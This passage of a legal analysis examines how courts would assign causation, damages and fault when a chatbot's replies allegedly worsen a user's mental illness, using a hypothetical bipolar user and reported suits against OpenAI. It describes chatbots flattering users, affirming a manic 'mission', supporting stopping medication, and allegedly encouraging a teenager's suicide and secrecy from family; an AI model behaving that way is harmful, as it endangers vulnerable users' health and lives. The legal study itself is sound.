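The developer will say that Maya is an adult who knew her diagnosis and chose to stop taking her pills. Patients are entitled to refuse medication, and they often do so for the understandable reason that it dulls their feelings. The ordinary rule applies to this choice, not the special rules on suicide. Under the ordinary rule, a later act does not relieve the wrongdoer of liability if it was a foreseeable result of the wrong.

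If the wrong was supporting her complaints about the medication, the replies were careless because she might decide to stop taking it. Treating that decision as breaking the chain of causation would make the duty meaningless, as the House of Lords recognised in Reeves. It would matter little whether she was well or already becoming manic when she decided.

Maya's state of mind matters more if the chatbot's only wrong was affirming her mission. That wrong creates the risk that a mistaken belief hardens and she acts on it. If she wrote in a message that the pills were interfering with her mission, that would be strong evidence that the belief led her to stop taking them. If she stopped in the second week only because she felt dulled, before the belief had taken hold, the same mania would probably fall outside that risk.

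The developer's defense would be strongest if she had made an informed choice. If she had read about the risk of relapse, talked it over with her sister and decided to accept it, and the chatbot had merely agreed, a jury could reasonably conclude that the decision was hers. But her choice would be less informed if the chatbot had supported her complaint and left out the danger of stopping.

Her hospital stay, job loss and later depression are ordinary consequences of a manic episode, so she would have little trouble showing that they fall within the limits of proximate cause. But if she died by suicide during that depression, her parents could lose a negligence claim for her death in California, even if the developer was already liable for the mania and the depression, unless they proved that she had been unable to resist the impulse.

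## The eggshell-plaintiff rule and worsening of an existing illness

Once Maya has proved that the chatbot's wrongful replies caused her mania, her bipolar disorder matters to how much the developer must pay. The developer can argue that some of her losses would have happened anyway, which can reduce the award considerably. It can also argue that the same replies would not have hurt most people, but that rarely helps a defendant who is already liable.

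### The rule and its limit

Under the eggshell-plaintiff rule, a wrongdoer is liable for the full harm even if the victim was unusually fragile. The rule is named for an imaginary victim whose skull is as thin as an eggshell, and English and Canadian lawyers call it the thin-skull rule. The Restatement of 1965 mentioned only physical fragility. Section 31 of the Restatement (Third) also covers mental conditions, and it applies even if the harm is of a type the wrongdoer would not have expected.

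*CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025), the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction on the rule, requires jurors to award full compensation even if the claimant was "more susceptible to injury than a normally healthy person", and even if a healthy person would not have suffered a similar injury. Maya needs both parts of the instruction, because most people who talk to a flattering chatbot for eight weeks do not become manic.

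Under the eggshell-plaintiff rule, a person who causes some injury is liable for its full extent, foreseeable or not, but the rule applies only after the claimant has established liability. In Benn v. Thomas (1994), a case in Harvard's *B. Proximate Cause*, Loras Benn, who had heart disease, broke his ankle and bruised his chest in a road accident and died of a heart attack six days later. The Iowa Supreme Court held that jurors should have heard the rule. Benn's estate still had to prove that the accident set off the heart attack.

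Maya's fragility likewise cannot prove duty, breach or factual cause. If the developer took reasonable care for its users, including those with bipolar disorder, her unusual reaction does not make its conduct careless. A California appeal court wrote in 1954 that a wrongdoer "takes the person he injures as he finds him", so the rule applies only when a wrongdoer has injured someone.

The rule also would not obviously help her parents if she died by suicide. California's uncontrollable-impulse test limits which harms a negligent defendant is liable for, and the eggshell rule concerns the size of a harm already within those limits.

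### Two minor car crashes

The best-known American case on mental fragility is the Second Circuit's *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corp.* (1970). In September 1964, a rented car crossed a double yellow line in New York and hit the car carrying 14-year-old Cynthia Steinhauser and her parents. Nobody was physically injured. Within minutes she was highly agitated, and over the following days she came to believe that knives and bullets were coming through the windows. She attempted suicide, spent long periods in psychiatric hospitals and was diagnosed with schizophrenia.

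Her doctors testified that she was predisposed to schizophrenia and that the crash was the "precipitating cause". One thought she might have led a normal life without it. The defense expert believed she already had schizophrenia before the crash, relying mostly on a history she had given at the hospital, which included a fall from a horse and grief over the sale of another horse.

The trial judge made Cynthia's lawyer choose between claiming that she had been perfectly normal before the crash and admitting that she had already had the disease. He said there was no position in between. After several hours the jurors asked whether they had to find for Cynthia if the crash was "the precipitating factor, but not the cause". The judge reread his original instruction, and ten minutes later the jurors found for the defendants.

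Judge Henry Friendly, writing for the appeal court, ordered a new trial. The jury should have been free to find, on the medical evidence, that Cynthia was not schizophrenic before the crash but had some degree of pathology that an emotional trauma might have activated.

Lawyers for chatbot users can end up in the same position even when no judge forces them into it. The Shamblins allege that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness, which is a stronger claim than that it activated a predisposition. If OpenAI finds an old therapist's note, a family that has insisted on perfect health will look unreliable. Pleading both theories makes such a discovery much less harmful. Jacob Irwin, who reports no earlier diagnosis, could make the argument that Cynthia's lawyer tried to make.

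The Appellate Division of the Supreme Court of New York applied the same reasoning in *Bartolone v. Jeckovich* (1984). Angelo Bartolone, a 48-year-old carpenter, suffered whiplash and back strain in a four-car collision in Niagara Falls. He had lived alone and spent about four hours a day on bodybuilding. His experts said that he had a dormant schizophrenic illness and that his fitness gave him the sense of control he needed to cope with it. The injuries were slight, but he believed that his body was failing, and he became permanently psychotic.

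The defense expert, who blamed the claim on a wish for money, had never seen Bartolone. The jury awarded Bartolone $500,000. The trial judge thought a minor accident could not have caused a total breakdown and ordered a new trial unless Bartolone accepted $30,000. The appeal court restored the full verdict.

These decisions help users whose illness was latent or in remission when the conversations began, but those users will have a harder time proving their cases. A driver who crosses a double yellow line is plainly careless, and Cynthia's symptoms began within minutes. The defense expert in her case also agreed that emotional strain can induce schizophrenia in a predisposed person. Chatbot developers are unlikely to concede anything similar, and Maya's decline took weeks, so other things could have contributed.

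### The chance that the illness would have come anyway

In his advice for the second trial, Friendly said that Cynthia's predisposition would not defeat her claim, but that the defendants could explore the probability that she would have developed schizophrenia anyway, because it might greatly affect the damages. He thought the evidence suggested that she was "a good prospect" for the disease.

Friendly relied on a New York case from 1911, McCahill v. New York Transportation Co. A taxi had broken the thigh of a man who then died of delirium tremens, a dangerous reaction to alcohol withdrawal. A doctor said the injury had brought it on sooner. The taxi company was liable for his death, but the likelihood that he would have died early anyway could reduce the award. Friendly also cited Dillon v. Twin State Gas (1932), in which a boy lost his balance on a New Hampshire bridge, grabbed an exposed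 electric wire and died of the shock. If he would have fallen to his death without touching the wire, the power company had deprived him of only a moment of life.

Few psychiatric illnesses are as predictable as a fall from a bridge. Friendly recognized that nobody could forecast Cynthia's future exactly, but he thought it should still be considered, and called it a problem "for which a jury is ideally suited". That may be optimistic, since jurors who have just heard that psychiatrists cannot predict a patient's future are not obviously better able to do so. But they have to put a figure on the loss, and leaving out the illness would mean assuming that it would never have returned.

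This reduction is consistent with the rule that a jury's doubts about causation do not reduce an award, because the two rules apply to different uncertainties. If jurors think there is a 30 percent chance that Maya would have become manic that same month without the wrongful replies, she has proved that the replies caused this episode, and the remaining doubt does not reduce her award. If they also think there is a 30 percent chance that she would have had a disabling relapse three years later, they reduce her award for lost wages from that date onward, because she might not have earned those wages anyway.

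In a suicide case, a developer could make this argument about the dead person's life expectancy. OpenAI, for example, might say that Adam Raine's history of suicidal thoughts made a long life less certain. Any reduction in damages should usually be small, because most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, and a jury would need evidence about Raine's own risk before reducing damages.

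Friendly also noted that liability insurance softens the eggshell rule by spreading its cost. A developer whose policy excludes generative AI would have to pay a very fragile user's damages itself.

### Psychiatric harm without physical injury

Some courts limit the eggshell rule where the claimant's only injury is psychiatric. Canada's limit comes from Mustapha v. Culligan of Canada (2008). Waddah Mustapha saw a dead fly and part of another in an unopened bottle of drinking water he was about to install at home. He developed major depression, phobias and anxiety. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the supplier had been careless and that the flies had caused his illness, but he lost. The experts had described his reaction as "highly unusual" and "very individual", according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada denies recovery in fly in the bottle case*.

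In Mustapha v. Culligan, the court required the claimant to show that mental injury was foreseeable in a person of ordinary fortitude, meaning someone with normal emotional resilience. *Mental Injuries*, a CBABC guide for lawyers in British Columbia, explains that the defendant has to take the claimant as it finds him only after he has met that threshold. Since Saadati v. Moorhead (2017), a Canadian claimant need not have a recognized psychiatric diagnosis, but the threshold remains. A claimant with brittle bones does not have to show that the same blow would have broken an ordinary person's bones, and *Mustapha v. Culligan of Canada Ltd* (2008), a comment from York University, points out that the threshold is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that the law treats mental and physical injuries alike.

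Under this rule, Maya's claim could fail before the eggshell rule applied. A developer would argue that a person of ordinary fortitude would be amused or puzzled if her chatbot agreed that she had a special mission, and would not end up in a hospital.

English law relaxes the threshold for people in physical danger. In Page v Smith (1995), Ronald Page was unhurt in a car crash, but a chronic fatigue illness he had had on and off for about 20 years returned and became permanent. The House of Lords held by a majority that he was a primary victim, meaning someone directly involved in the event, and that foreseeable physical injury was enough even though he suffered none. York University's *Mustapha* (2007) explains that a bystander, or secondary victim, must still show that psychiatric illness was foreseeable in a person of normal fortitude. An English court applying the primary-victim rule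 to Mustapha would still have asked whether the bottle put him in physical danger.

A suicidal user's family could rely on *Page*, because a careless reply to a suicidal person risks physical injury. In *Donachie v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester* (2004), police supervisors repeatedly sent an officer to attend to a faulty tracking device under a suspect's car. He developed a psychiatric illness and then had a stroke. The Court of Appeal found for him because physical injury had been foreseeable, although his existing high blood pressure made him unusually vulnerable. But in 2007 the House of Lords refused to extend *Page* to a man who became depressed on learning that past exposure to asbestos might make him ill. English courts may therefore confine *Page* to sudden events, which would exclude eight weeks of chat.

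American rules vary. North Carolina's jury instruction for traffic cases, *Proximate Cause* (UNC School of Government, 2024), requires jurors to consider whether the conduct could reasonably have been expected to injure a person of ordinary physical or mental condition. California uses a similar test in claims for emotional distress alone. In Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals (1980), a case about a mistaken diagnosis of syphilis, the California Supreme Court required distress so serious that a normally constituted person could not cope with it.

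A developer could rely on *Molien* against any user who had no physical injury. Maya can answer that she is suing over a recognized illness rather than ordinary distress, with a hospital stay and a medical cause, her missed medication. A test based on normal resilience also seems a poor fit for harm that comes from stopping a drug she needs. No appeal court has decided whether the *Molien* standard applies to mental illness that a chatbot has made worse.

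### When the developer knows of the illness

The ordinary-fortitude rule protects defendants from having to guess at hidden weaknesses, so the reason for it disappears if the defendant knows of the weakness. In *Mustapha*, the court wrote that where a defendant had "actual knowledge of the plaintiff's particular sensibilities", judges need not apply the requirement strictly. A contributor to the ODG archive of emails among legal scholars compared this with the Australian decision *Tame v New South Wales*, under which an earlier relationship between the parties could also excuse a claimant's lack of normal fortitude.

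English judges apply the same principle to stress at work. In Hatton v Sutherland (2002), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may usually assume its staff can withstand the normal pressures of the job, unless it knows or ought to know of a particular vulnerability. Maya's case is the clearest test of this principle because she typed her diagnosis into the chat, so the developer can no longer treat her as a stranger with a hidden vulnerability.

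Her difficulty is that the company's staff may never have read the message. The law treats what a manager learns on the job as known to the company, so an employer knows of an illness once a manager reads a doctor's letter about it. But that rule depends on the manager being the company's agent, and under the Restatement (Third) of Agency a computer program cannot be an agent.

Developers can also cite Quoine v B2C2 (2020), in which a faulty trading platform let software buy and sell cryptocurrency at absurd prices. Singapore's highest court had to decide what one of the traders knew, and the majority considered what the programmer of its software had known. By that reasoning, a chatbot's developer knew when it built the product that some users would have bipolar disorder, but not that Maya did. But the trading program followed fixed rules and was not built to learn about the people on the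 other side of a trade.

A claimant has several replies. Under California's law on electronic transactions, a record counts as received "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". Receiving a message is not the same as knowing its contents, but the provision is evidence that the law does not always require a human reader. A company that invited customers to write and left their letters unopened would get little sympathy if it pleaded ignorance. When Air Canada suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes, a British Columbia tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and made the airline pay (Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024).

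The best evidence would be how the system used the information. If its memory feature stored Maya's diagnosis and its replies in the fifth week mentioned it, the developer had designed a product that used the diagnosis to hold her attention. It would then be hard to argue that the company lacked the information for safety purposes. A diagnosis that sat in a log without affecting any reply would be weaker evidence. A safety flag would be stronger, and a human reviewer's note would settle the question.

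The result could also depend on the wording of the legal test, and an unread message might be enough in an English court but not in a Canadian one. Canada's exception requires *actual* knowledge, so a Canadian judge might want proof that a person, or at least a part of the system designed for the task, had registered the diagnosis. Under *Hatton*, it is enough that the employer ought to have known.

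Some users who mention an illness are writing fiction, asking for a friend, or relying on self-diagnosis, so a single mention of bipolar disorder is weaker evidence than a doctor's letter. Maya stated her diagnosis plainly and then complained for weeks about the medication for it, which very few people would do in a story. If she had only hinted at her illness, the developer could fairly say it had no reason to treat her differently.

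If courts equated what a developer knows with what its system stores, developers would have a reason to store less. Courts could reduce that incentive by basing knowledge on what the system could readily have recognized, whether or not the developer kept the information.

### Thin skulls and crumbling skulls

The eggshell rule is easiest to apply to a person who was fragile but well. Many claimants were already ill, and California has a companion jury instruction for them, CACI No. 3927. A claimant cannot recover for a condition she had before the defendant's conduct, but if that conduct made her "physical or emotional condition" worse, jurors must compensate her for the worsening. *The eggshell plaintiff*, an article in Plaintiff Magazine, quotes this language and advises asking for both instructions. The magazine is written for claimants' lawyers.

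John Jacquez, who had an existing condition before his alleged crisis, needs the aggravation instruction most. Maya's lawyer could ask for both the aggravation and eggshell-plaintiff instructions, since she had a diagnosed disorder but no symptoms. Neither instruction requires proof that the defendant created the illness. Michigan Public reported that jurors in K.G.M.'s case against Meta and Google did not have to decide whether the companies had created the illness either.

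Canadian lawyers describe the distinction as one between a "thin skull" and a "crumbling skull." A thin skull would have stayed whole if nobody had struck it, while a crumbling skull was already deteriorating, so the defendant pays only for making it deteriorate faster or further. The leading case is Athey v. Leonati (1996). Jon Athey had a history of back trouble, was in two car accidents in 1991, and later herniated a disc while stretching at a gym. The trial judge attributed 25 percent of the injury to the accidents and the rest to his existing back trouble, and awarded him 25 percent of his loss.

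The Supreme Court of Canada awarded the claimant full damages because the accidents had been necessary to the injury and nobody had found a measurable risk that the disc would have herniated without them. A defendant cannot reduce an award because an innocent condition also contributed, but it can do so by showing what harm the condition would have caused anyway. Alexi's *The crumbling skull rule* quotes the court's description of the condition as part of the claimant's "original position", which damages are supposed to restore and not improve.

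In the earlier example, the replies accounted for only 5 percent of Maya's risk, but she would have stayed well without them. If a jury awarded her 5 percent of her $1,200,000 loss, she would receive $60,000. Under *Athey* she would recover the full amount, less a deduction for any relapse she would have had later anyway.

That later relapse need not be more likely than not to reduce the award. Canadian courts value such risks according to their likelihood, as the decision in Alexi's *Athey v. Leonati* explains, so a 25 percent chance of the same loss can reduce that part of the award by a quarter. Expert testimony in psychiatric cases is often less precise, but the judge still has to convert it into a sum. In a British Columbia case that BC Injury Law's *crumbling skull* describes, a psychiatrist thought that most of Mr. Sangha's symptoms came from his earlier mental illness. He also testified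 that a car accident had aggravated Mr. Sangha's mood symptoms, which then worsened his pain, in a cycle that had continued ever since.

### The English dispute over divisible illness

If a harm can be divided, a defendant can be held liable for only the part it caused. English courts disagreed for years about whether psychiatric illness can be divided in this way. In *Hatton*, Lady Justice Hale held that an employer should pay only for the share of an illness that its wrong caused, unless the harm is "truly indivisible". Separately, she held that damages could be reduced if a vulnerable claimant might have broken down anyway.

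In Dickins v O2 (2008), another workplace stress case, Lady Justice Smith doubted that a judge should divide the damages merely because an innocent cause had also contributed. In a later lecture, quoted in 12KBW's *BAE Systems (Operations) Ltd v M Konczak (2017)*, she explained that people who break down under stress usually go quite suddenly from being under strain to being ill. She found it illogical for a judge to say that nobody can measure the contribution of the employer's wrong and then award a percentage for it.

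The Court of Appeal settled most of the argument in BAE Systems v Konczak (2017). Mrs. Konczak had a history of stress and problems at work, and she became ill after her line manager made a sexist comment. An employment tribunal awarded her more than £360,000, according to Employment Cases Update's *BAE Systems (Operations) Ltd v Konczak [2017] EWCA Civ 1188*. Her employer appealed because it was not legally responsible for most of that history.

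Lord Justice Underhill preferred Hale's approach and wrote that a tribunal should look for a rational way to separate the part of the illness that the wrong caused, for example when an existing illness becomes more severe or lasts longer. BAE still lost because the comment had been the final straw and the evidence gave the tribunal no way to divide the breakdown that followed, as Doyle Clayton's *Court of Appeal Guidance on Discrimination Awards* explains.

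Apportionment depends on whether the harm can be divided, not on whether its causes can. Two people may share the blame for a broken leg, for example, but the leg is still a single injury. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Colt Technology Services Ltd v Mr J B Brown* (2018) shows how easily a court can confuse divisible causes with divisible harm. A tribunal had sorted the events behind Mr. Brown's breakdown into discriminatory and other events, judged the discriminatory ones more important, and awarded him 70 percent of his loss. Lady Wise sent the case back because the tribunal should first have examined his condition and decided whether any part of the suffering came from the discrimination.

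Deka Chambers' *The divisibility of psychiatric injury and taking the stress out of apportionment* (2017) argues that a court should try to divide an illness with several outside causes into the harm done by each. If the person was merely vulnerable, the court should instead discount the damages by the chance that they would have had a breakdown later anyway. Maya's disorder was dormant, so an English judge would probably use the discount. If she was also losing sleep over a bereavement, the judge might first try to identify the harm that the bereavement had caused.

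Smith's objection is persuasive where a judge has only a doctor's impression of several pressures acting together, but less so where there is a dated record of symptoms. Lord Justice Irwin wrote in *Konczak* that experts should consider whether the claimant had already developed a milder disorder before the final illness. A chat log is unusually good evidence of that. If Maya's messages were already hurried and grandiose before any wrongful reply, an expert might attribute a mild episode to her disorder and the later delusions to the chatbot. If she was calm until the replies began to affirm her mission, the harm may be indivisible.

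### The first half of Maya's damages

Suppose the jury values all the losses from Maya's episode at $1,200,000. Of that, $480,000 is economic loss (hospital bills and lost earnings) and $720,000 is non-economic loss (distress and lost enjoyment of life). Experts for both sides think she would have had a milder relapse some years later even with a careful chatbot. They estimate that this relapse would have caused a quarter of each kind of loss. They would have to base these opinions on relapse rates among patients like her and on her own four stable years.

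The developer's wrong therefore cost her $900,000, before the jury considers anyone else's fault.

| Finding | Economic loss | Non-economic loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter would have come anyway | $360,000 | $540,000 | $900,000 |
| Indivisible injury, no reduction | $480,000 | $720,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Indivisible injury, English discount of a quarter for vulnerability | $360,000 | $540,000 | $900,000 |
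| Divided and then discounted for the same illness, by mistake | $270,000 | $405,000 | $675,000 |

The $300,000 difference between the first two rows depends largely on whether Maya must prove which losses the chatbot caused or the developer must prove which were coming anyway. Whoever has that burden loses money when the evidence is unclear. In *Hatton*, Hale left it to the defendant to raise the issue. Berman & Simmons' *Representing Eggshell Plaintiffs* reports that Justice Lipez of Maine would have given defendants the burden of proof as well, reasoning that the hardship should fall on the wrongdoer and not on an innocent claimant. Colorado's Supreme Court went further in *Newbury v. Vogel* (1963) and held that if nobody can separate the old condition from the new harm, the defendant pays for all of it.

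California's two instructions do not cover harm that jurors cannot separate. If a judge followed the Colorado rule and the experts could not agree on an estimate, Maya would receive $1,200,000.

In England, as the third row shows, she may not receive that sum even if her injury is indivisible, because a judge can still reduce damages for the chance of a later relapse. Her lawyers should also watch for the error in the fourth row, where the judge counts one illness twice by taking off a quarter for her disorder and another quarter for her vulnerability to relapse.

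Asking for the reduction can weaken the developer's defense on causation. Its expert has to describe how Maya would have fared with a careful chatbot, and an expert who says she would have had a milder relapse years later has conceded that this episode would not have happened when it did. A developer that hopes to win outright on causation may prefer not to call that expert.

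## Dividing fault and damages among user, developer and others

A quarter of Maya's loss is deducted for the relapse her disorder would have caused anyway, which leaves $900,000. The chatbot's wrongful replies caused all of that remaining loss, but the developer may not have to pay all of it. Maya missed appointments and stopped her medication without seeing her psychiatrist, and he failed to follow up on the missed appointments. If their conduct was careless and contributed to her illness, jurors divide responsibility among Maya, the psychiatrist and the developer by fault.

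### Why an illness has no share of fault

Taking off that quarter divided the loss by cause. To divide it by fault, jurors compare how far each person fell short of reasonable care and assign each a percentage, for a total of 100. Maya's disorder gets no percentage because having an illness is not careless.

In Richards v. Owens-Illinois (1997), the California Supreme Court held that a company that had done nothing legally wrong could not be assigned a share of fault, even if its product had harmed the plaintiff. A man with lung disease had worked with asbestos and smoked, and the asbestos manufacturer wanted the jury to assign some of the fault to the tobacco companies. California law at the time protected tobacco sellers from suits over harm caused by smoking, so the court reasoned that selling cigarettes was not a legal wrong.

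Expert testimony can lead jurors to mistakenly assign a share of responsibility to the illness. A psychiatrist asked what caused an episode may well answer in percentages, and a juror may copy the figure onto the verdict form. Suppose the right division is 60 percent to the developer, 30 to the psychiatrist and 10 to Maya, but the jurors first put 40 percent on her disorder and divide the rest in the same proportions. The developer's share falls to 36 percent, and the amount it owes for her $540,000 of non-economic loss falls from $324,000 to $194,400, although the $540,000 already excludes the harm the illness would have caused anyway. The jury in the social media trial avoided this problem by dividing responsibility only between the two companies, 70/30.

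### When an ill user can be at fault

California has applied comparative fault since Li v. Yellow Cab (1975), and its Supreme Court extended the rule to strict product liability in Daly v. General Motors (1978). A developer can therefore ask for reduced damages whether the claimant pleads negligence or defective design.

Many American courts judge mentally ill people more leniently when they are the ones who were hurt than when they injured someone else. In California, a defendant gets no allowance for mental illness. In Bashi v. Wodarz (1996), a driver who caused two collisions said she had suffered a sudden breakdown, and the appeal court judged her as if she had been well. North Dakota's Supreme Court held in Champagne v. United States (1994) that jurors may take a patient's reduced capacity into account, and should not compare fault at all if the patient had no capacity to look after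 himself. The difference makes sense because a strict standard for drivers protects strangers on the road, whereas a person who neglects her own safety mostly harms herself.

Because Adam Raine was a minor, a California jury would compare his conduct with that of a reasonably careful 16-year-old of the same intelligence, knowledge and experience.

For an adult like Maya, the dates in the log also matter to her share of fault. In the first week she was still well and could have kept her appointment with the psychiatrist. By the seventh she was probably too ill for jurors to blame her much. Her late nights and talk of a mission may have been symptoms of her illness rather than carelessness.

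A patient who stops taking a prescribed drug without asking a doctor has usually been careless, and developers will make this argument because it needs no psychiatric theory. It is likely to come up in the suit over Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy whose parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her medication. *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. OpenAI could argue that a careful patient would have called her neurologist. Her parents could answer that she did seek advice, and that a detailed schedule looks like expert advice. No court has tested the parents' allegations.

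*Breaking the terms of use.* In its answer in Raine, as quoted by TechSpot, OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. "Unforeseeable" matters most legally, because in California misuse defeats a product claim outright only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Any other misuse can at most reduce the damages. OpenAI will find it hard to call Adam's use unforeseeable, because its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide, so it had evidently considered the possibility.

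Breaking a company's rule is not automatically careless either. Jurors would have to decide whether a careful teenager in his position would have followed it, and a suicidal person would struggle to obey a rule against being suicidal. The "sole risk" clause may not protect OpenAI, because Californian minors can generally cancel their contracts, and since Vandermark v. Ford (1964) manufacturers have not been able to use a contract with the buyer to escape strict liability for physical injuries. The parental consent rule may matter more to jurors, since a 16-year-old can understand that he needs a parent's permission.

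### Fault for the act the duty was meant to prevent

Some judges refuse to reduce damages when the defendant's job was to stop the claimant from doing the thing that hurt him. English and American courts have reached opposite results on almost identical facts.

In *Reeves*, an English case about a suicide in a police cell, a doctor had examined the prisoner, Martin Lynch, and found him of sound mind. The trial judge would have put all of the blame on Lynch, and the Court of Appeal put none on him. The House of Lords held him 50 per cent liable for his own death, as The Independent's *Police liable for prisoner's suicide* (1999) reported. Lord Hoffmann thought that blaming Lynch entirely would make the police's duty meaningless, while not blaming him at all would ignore the finding that he was of sound mind, though he was uneasy about that finding, which rested on a seven-minute interview.

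A user's depression can affect how much their damages are reduced for contributory negligence. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd*, the widow's lawyers argued at trial that her husband had been incapable of a "reasoned and rational" decision when he died by suicide. The House of Lords made no reduction, though Lord Scott would have taken off 20 percent. Clyde & Co's *Can there be contributory negligence in suicide cases?* (2019) explains that Lord Neuberger described a spectrum between sound and unsound mind, which Mrs Justice Whipple considered in a later English case. Damages can be reduced by up to about half for a person of sound mind, and may not be reduced at all for someone whose illness had overridden their autonomy. An English judge hearing a chatbot case would need psychiatric evidence about the user's last days, and much of it would come from the chat log.

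American courts have often refused to reduce damages for self-harm when the defendant had custody of the person. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a New Jersey hospital patient injured herself in a second suicide attempt when staff should have been watching her. The state's Supreme Court held that the hospital's duty included preventing that act, so the act could not count as her fault. Massachusetts reached the same result for a psychiatric patient in *McNamara v. Honeyman* (1989), as did Indiana for a prisoner in *Sauders v. County of Steuben* (1998). The Indiana ruling is the closest parallel to *Reeves*, but it allowed no reduction for the prisoner's share of fault.

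Courts are less generous to plaintiffs when the person who was harmed was not in custody. In Hobart v. Shin (1998), a student died by suicide while living independently and seeing a doctor. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed the jury to consider her own fault because, unlike a hospital patient, she had not handed over control of her safety.

A chatbot's user lives at home, like the student in Hobart, and the developer cannot lock a door or send a nurse, which favors reducing the damages. But neither the hospital nor the doctor in these cases had urged the patient on. If the wrong is a reply that encouraged suicide, the purpose of the duty is to keep the user from acting on that encouragement, and reducing the damages because the user acted on it would partly cancel the duty. This is a good argument for claimants, but no appeal court has ruled on it in a chatbot case.

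The same reasoning helps Maya with only part of her conduct. If the wrong was the chatbot's support for her wish to stop her medication, stopping it should not count against her. But a jury might assign her 10 percent of the fault for the appointments she missed while she was still well.

Jurors may divide fault even when they think a product caused the behavior. In 1998, Donald Schell, who had been depressed before, killed his wife, daughter, baby granddaughter and then himself about two days after he started taking the antidepressant Paxil. In Tobin v. SmithKline Beecham, a Wyoming jury found in 2001 that the drug was a legal cause of the deaths and awarded $8 million. It attributed 80 percent of the fault to the manufacturer and 20 percent to Schell, according to ABC News' *Jury*. The company's share was about $6.4 million.

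The 20 percent is hard to explain if the drug had taken away Schell's control, and easier if the jurors thought it had only weakened it. *Causality and collateral estoppel* (2003), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, discusses an attempt to have a federal court in Utah adopt the Tobin findings in another suicide case. A court might conceivably reuse a finding that a drug can cause suicide, but not a percentage that depended on Schell's own conduct. In a later Paxil case, the Seventh Circuit vacated a widow's $3 million award because of federal rules on drug labels, not because of anyone's share of fault, as Law360's *Dolin v. Smithkline Beecham Corporation, et al* records.

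### Parents, clinicians and deployers

A developer can also blame people who are not part of the lawsuit. In DaFonte v. Up-Right (1992), a 15-year-old farm worker hurt his arm in a grape harvester. The jury put 45 percent of the fault on his employer, 40 percent on the manufacturer and 15 percent on him. California's workers' compensation law protected the employer from the suit, but the state's Supreme Court still held that the manufacturer owed only 40 percent of the non-economic damages, so the boy could not recover the employer's share of those damages.

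*Parents.* In its answer in Raine, OpenAI blames others, most obviously his parents, for failing to respond to Adam's signs of distress. A careless parent's share of fault reduces that parent's own award. It can also reduce the other parent's award, because under DaFonte the developer pays only its own percentage of the non-economic loss, which is most of the loss when a child dies.

The evidence in his case may not support assigning his parents much of the fault. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see the signs, and if so, OpenAI can hardly blame them for missing those signs. OpenAI also announced its parental controls only after the family had sued (Carrier Management, 2025), too late to help them supervise him. A parent who ignored an alert from those controls today would be in a weaker position.

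*Clinicians.* Maya's psychiatrist saw her history first-hand and had a professional duty to her, so jurors might well assign him a large share of the fault. The developer has to prove his fault, normally with another psychiatrist's testimony. A defendant who doesn't prove others' fault may owe more, as *Rashidi v. Moser* (2014) illustrates. Hamid Rashidi lost the sight of one eye after treatment for a nosebleed and settled with the hospital before trial. The doctor lost at trial and wanted part of the settlement credited against the non-economic damages. The Supreme Court of California refused, noting that he would have owed proportionately less if he had established the fault of others at trial.

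Maya is usually safer suing both the developer and the psychiatrist. If she sues only the developer, its lawyers can blame the psychiatrist, who would have no lawyer there to defend him. California also caps non-economic damages against health care providers but not software companies, so in a larger case she could recover less for the psychiatrist's share than his percentage of fault would otherwise give her.

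*Deployers.* A deployer offers the public a chatbot built on another company's model, as a clinic or a wellness app might. If Maya had used such an app, its operator might have written the instructions that made the chatbot so agreeable, while the developer had trained that tendency into the model. In negligence, jurors would divide the fault between the two. Strict liability could be better for her, because Wimberly v. Derby Cycle (1997) held that companies in one product's chain of distribution are jointly liable for the whole loss, including the non-economic part. The companies would then divide the loss between themselves, probably under their contract. For discrimination suits over automated decisions, a Colorado statute will have courts divide fault between developers and deployers from January 2027.

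### The second half of Maya's damages

The jury finds the developer 60 percent at fault, the psychiatrist 30 percent and Maya 10 percent. How much Maya can collect from the developer depends on whether it is also liable for the psychiatrist's share.

Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect everything the two defendants owe from either of them, and the one who pays can recover the other's share. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage, so she bears the risk that one of them cannot pay. California applied the joint rule to the whole award until voters passed Proposition 51 in 1986, according to the DaFonte opinion on SCOCAL, an online archive of California Supreme Court decisions. Under the resulting statute, *Civil Code section 1431.2* (on Public.Law), liability for non-economic damages is "several only", while liability for economic damages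 remains joint.

The developer's bill in California has two parts:

- Economic loss is $360,000, less Maya's 10 percent. The developer can have to pay all of the remaining $324,000.
- Non-economic loss is $540,000. The developer owes its own 60 percent, which is also $324,000.

Maya can therefore make the developer pay $648,000. If the psychiatrist is solvent, the developer can recover his 30 percent share of the economic loss, $108,000, from him and ends up paying $540,000. Maya can collect the psychiatrist's $162,000 share of the non-economic loss only from him, so she goes without it if he has no money or insurance.

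| Rule | Maya's fault | Most the developer must pay | Developer's cost after contribution | Maya's total if both can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10% | $648,000 | $540,000 | $810,000 |
| Joint and several for the whole loss | 10% | $810,000 | $540,000 | $810,000 |
| Several for the whole loss | 10% | $540,000 | $540,000 | $810,000 |
| Any fault bars a negligence claim | 10% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
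| California, with the developer at 30% and the psychiatrist at 15% | 55% | $324,000 | $270,000 | $405,000 |
| 51 percent bar | 55% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Most American states bar a claimant whose share of fault reaches 50 or 51 percent, and a few, including Maryland, still bar a negligence claim for any fault. The treatment of an ill user's conduct therefore matters much more in those states than in California. A jury that blames Maya for stopping her medication as well as for missing appointments might assign her 55 percent of the fault. She would then keep $405,000 in California but get nothing in a state with a 51 percent bar.

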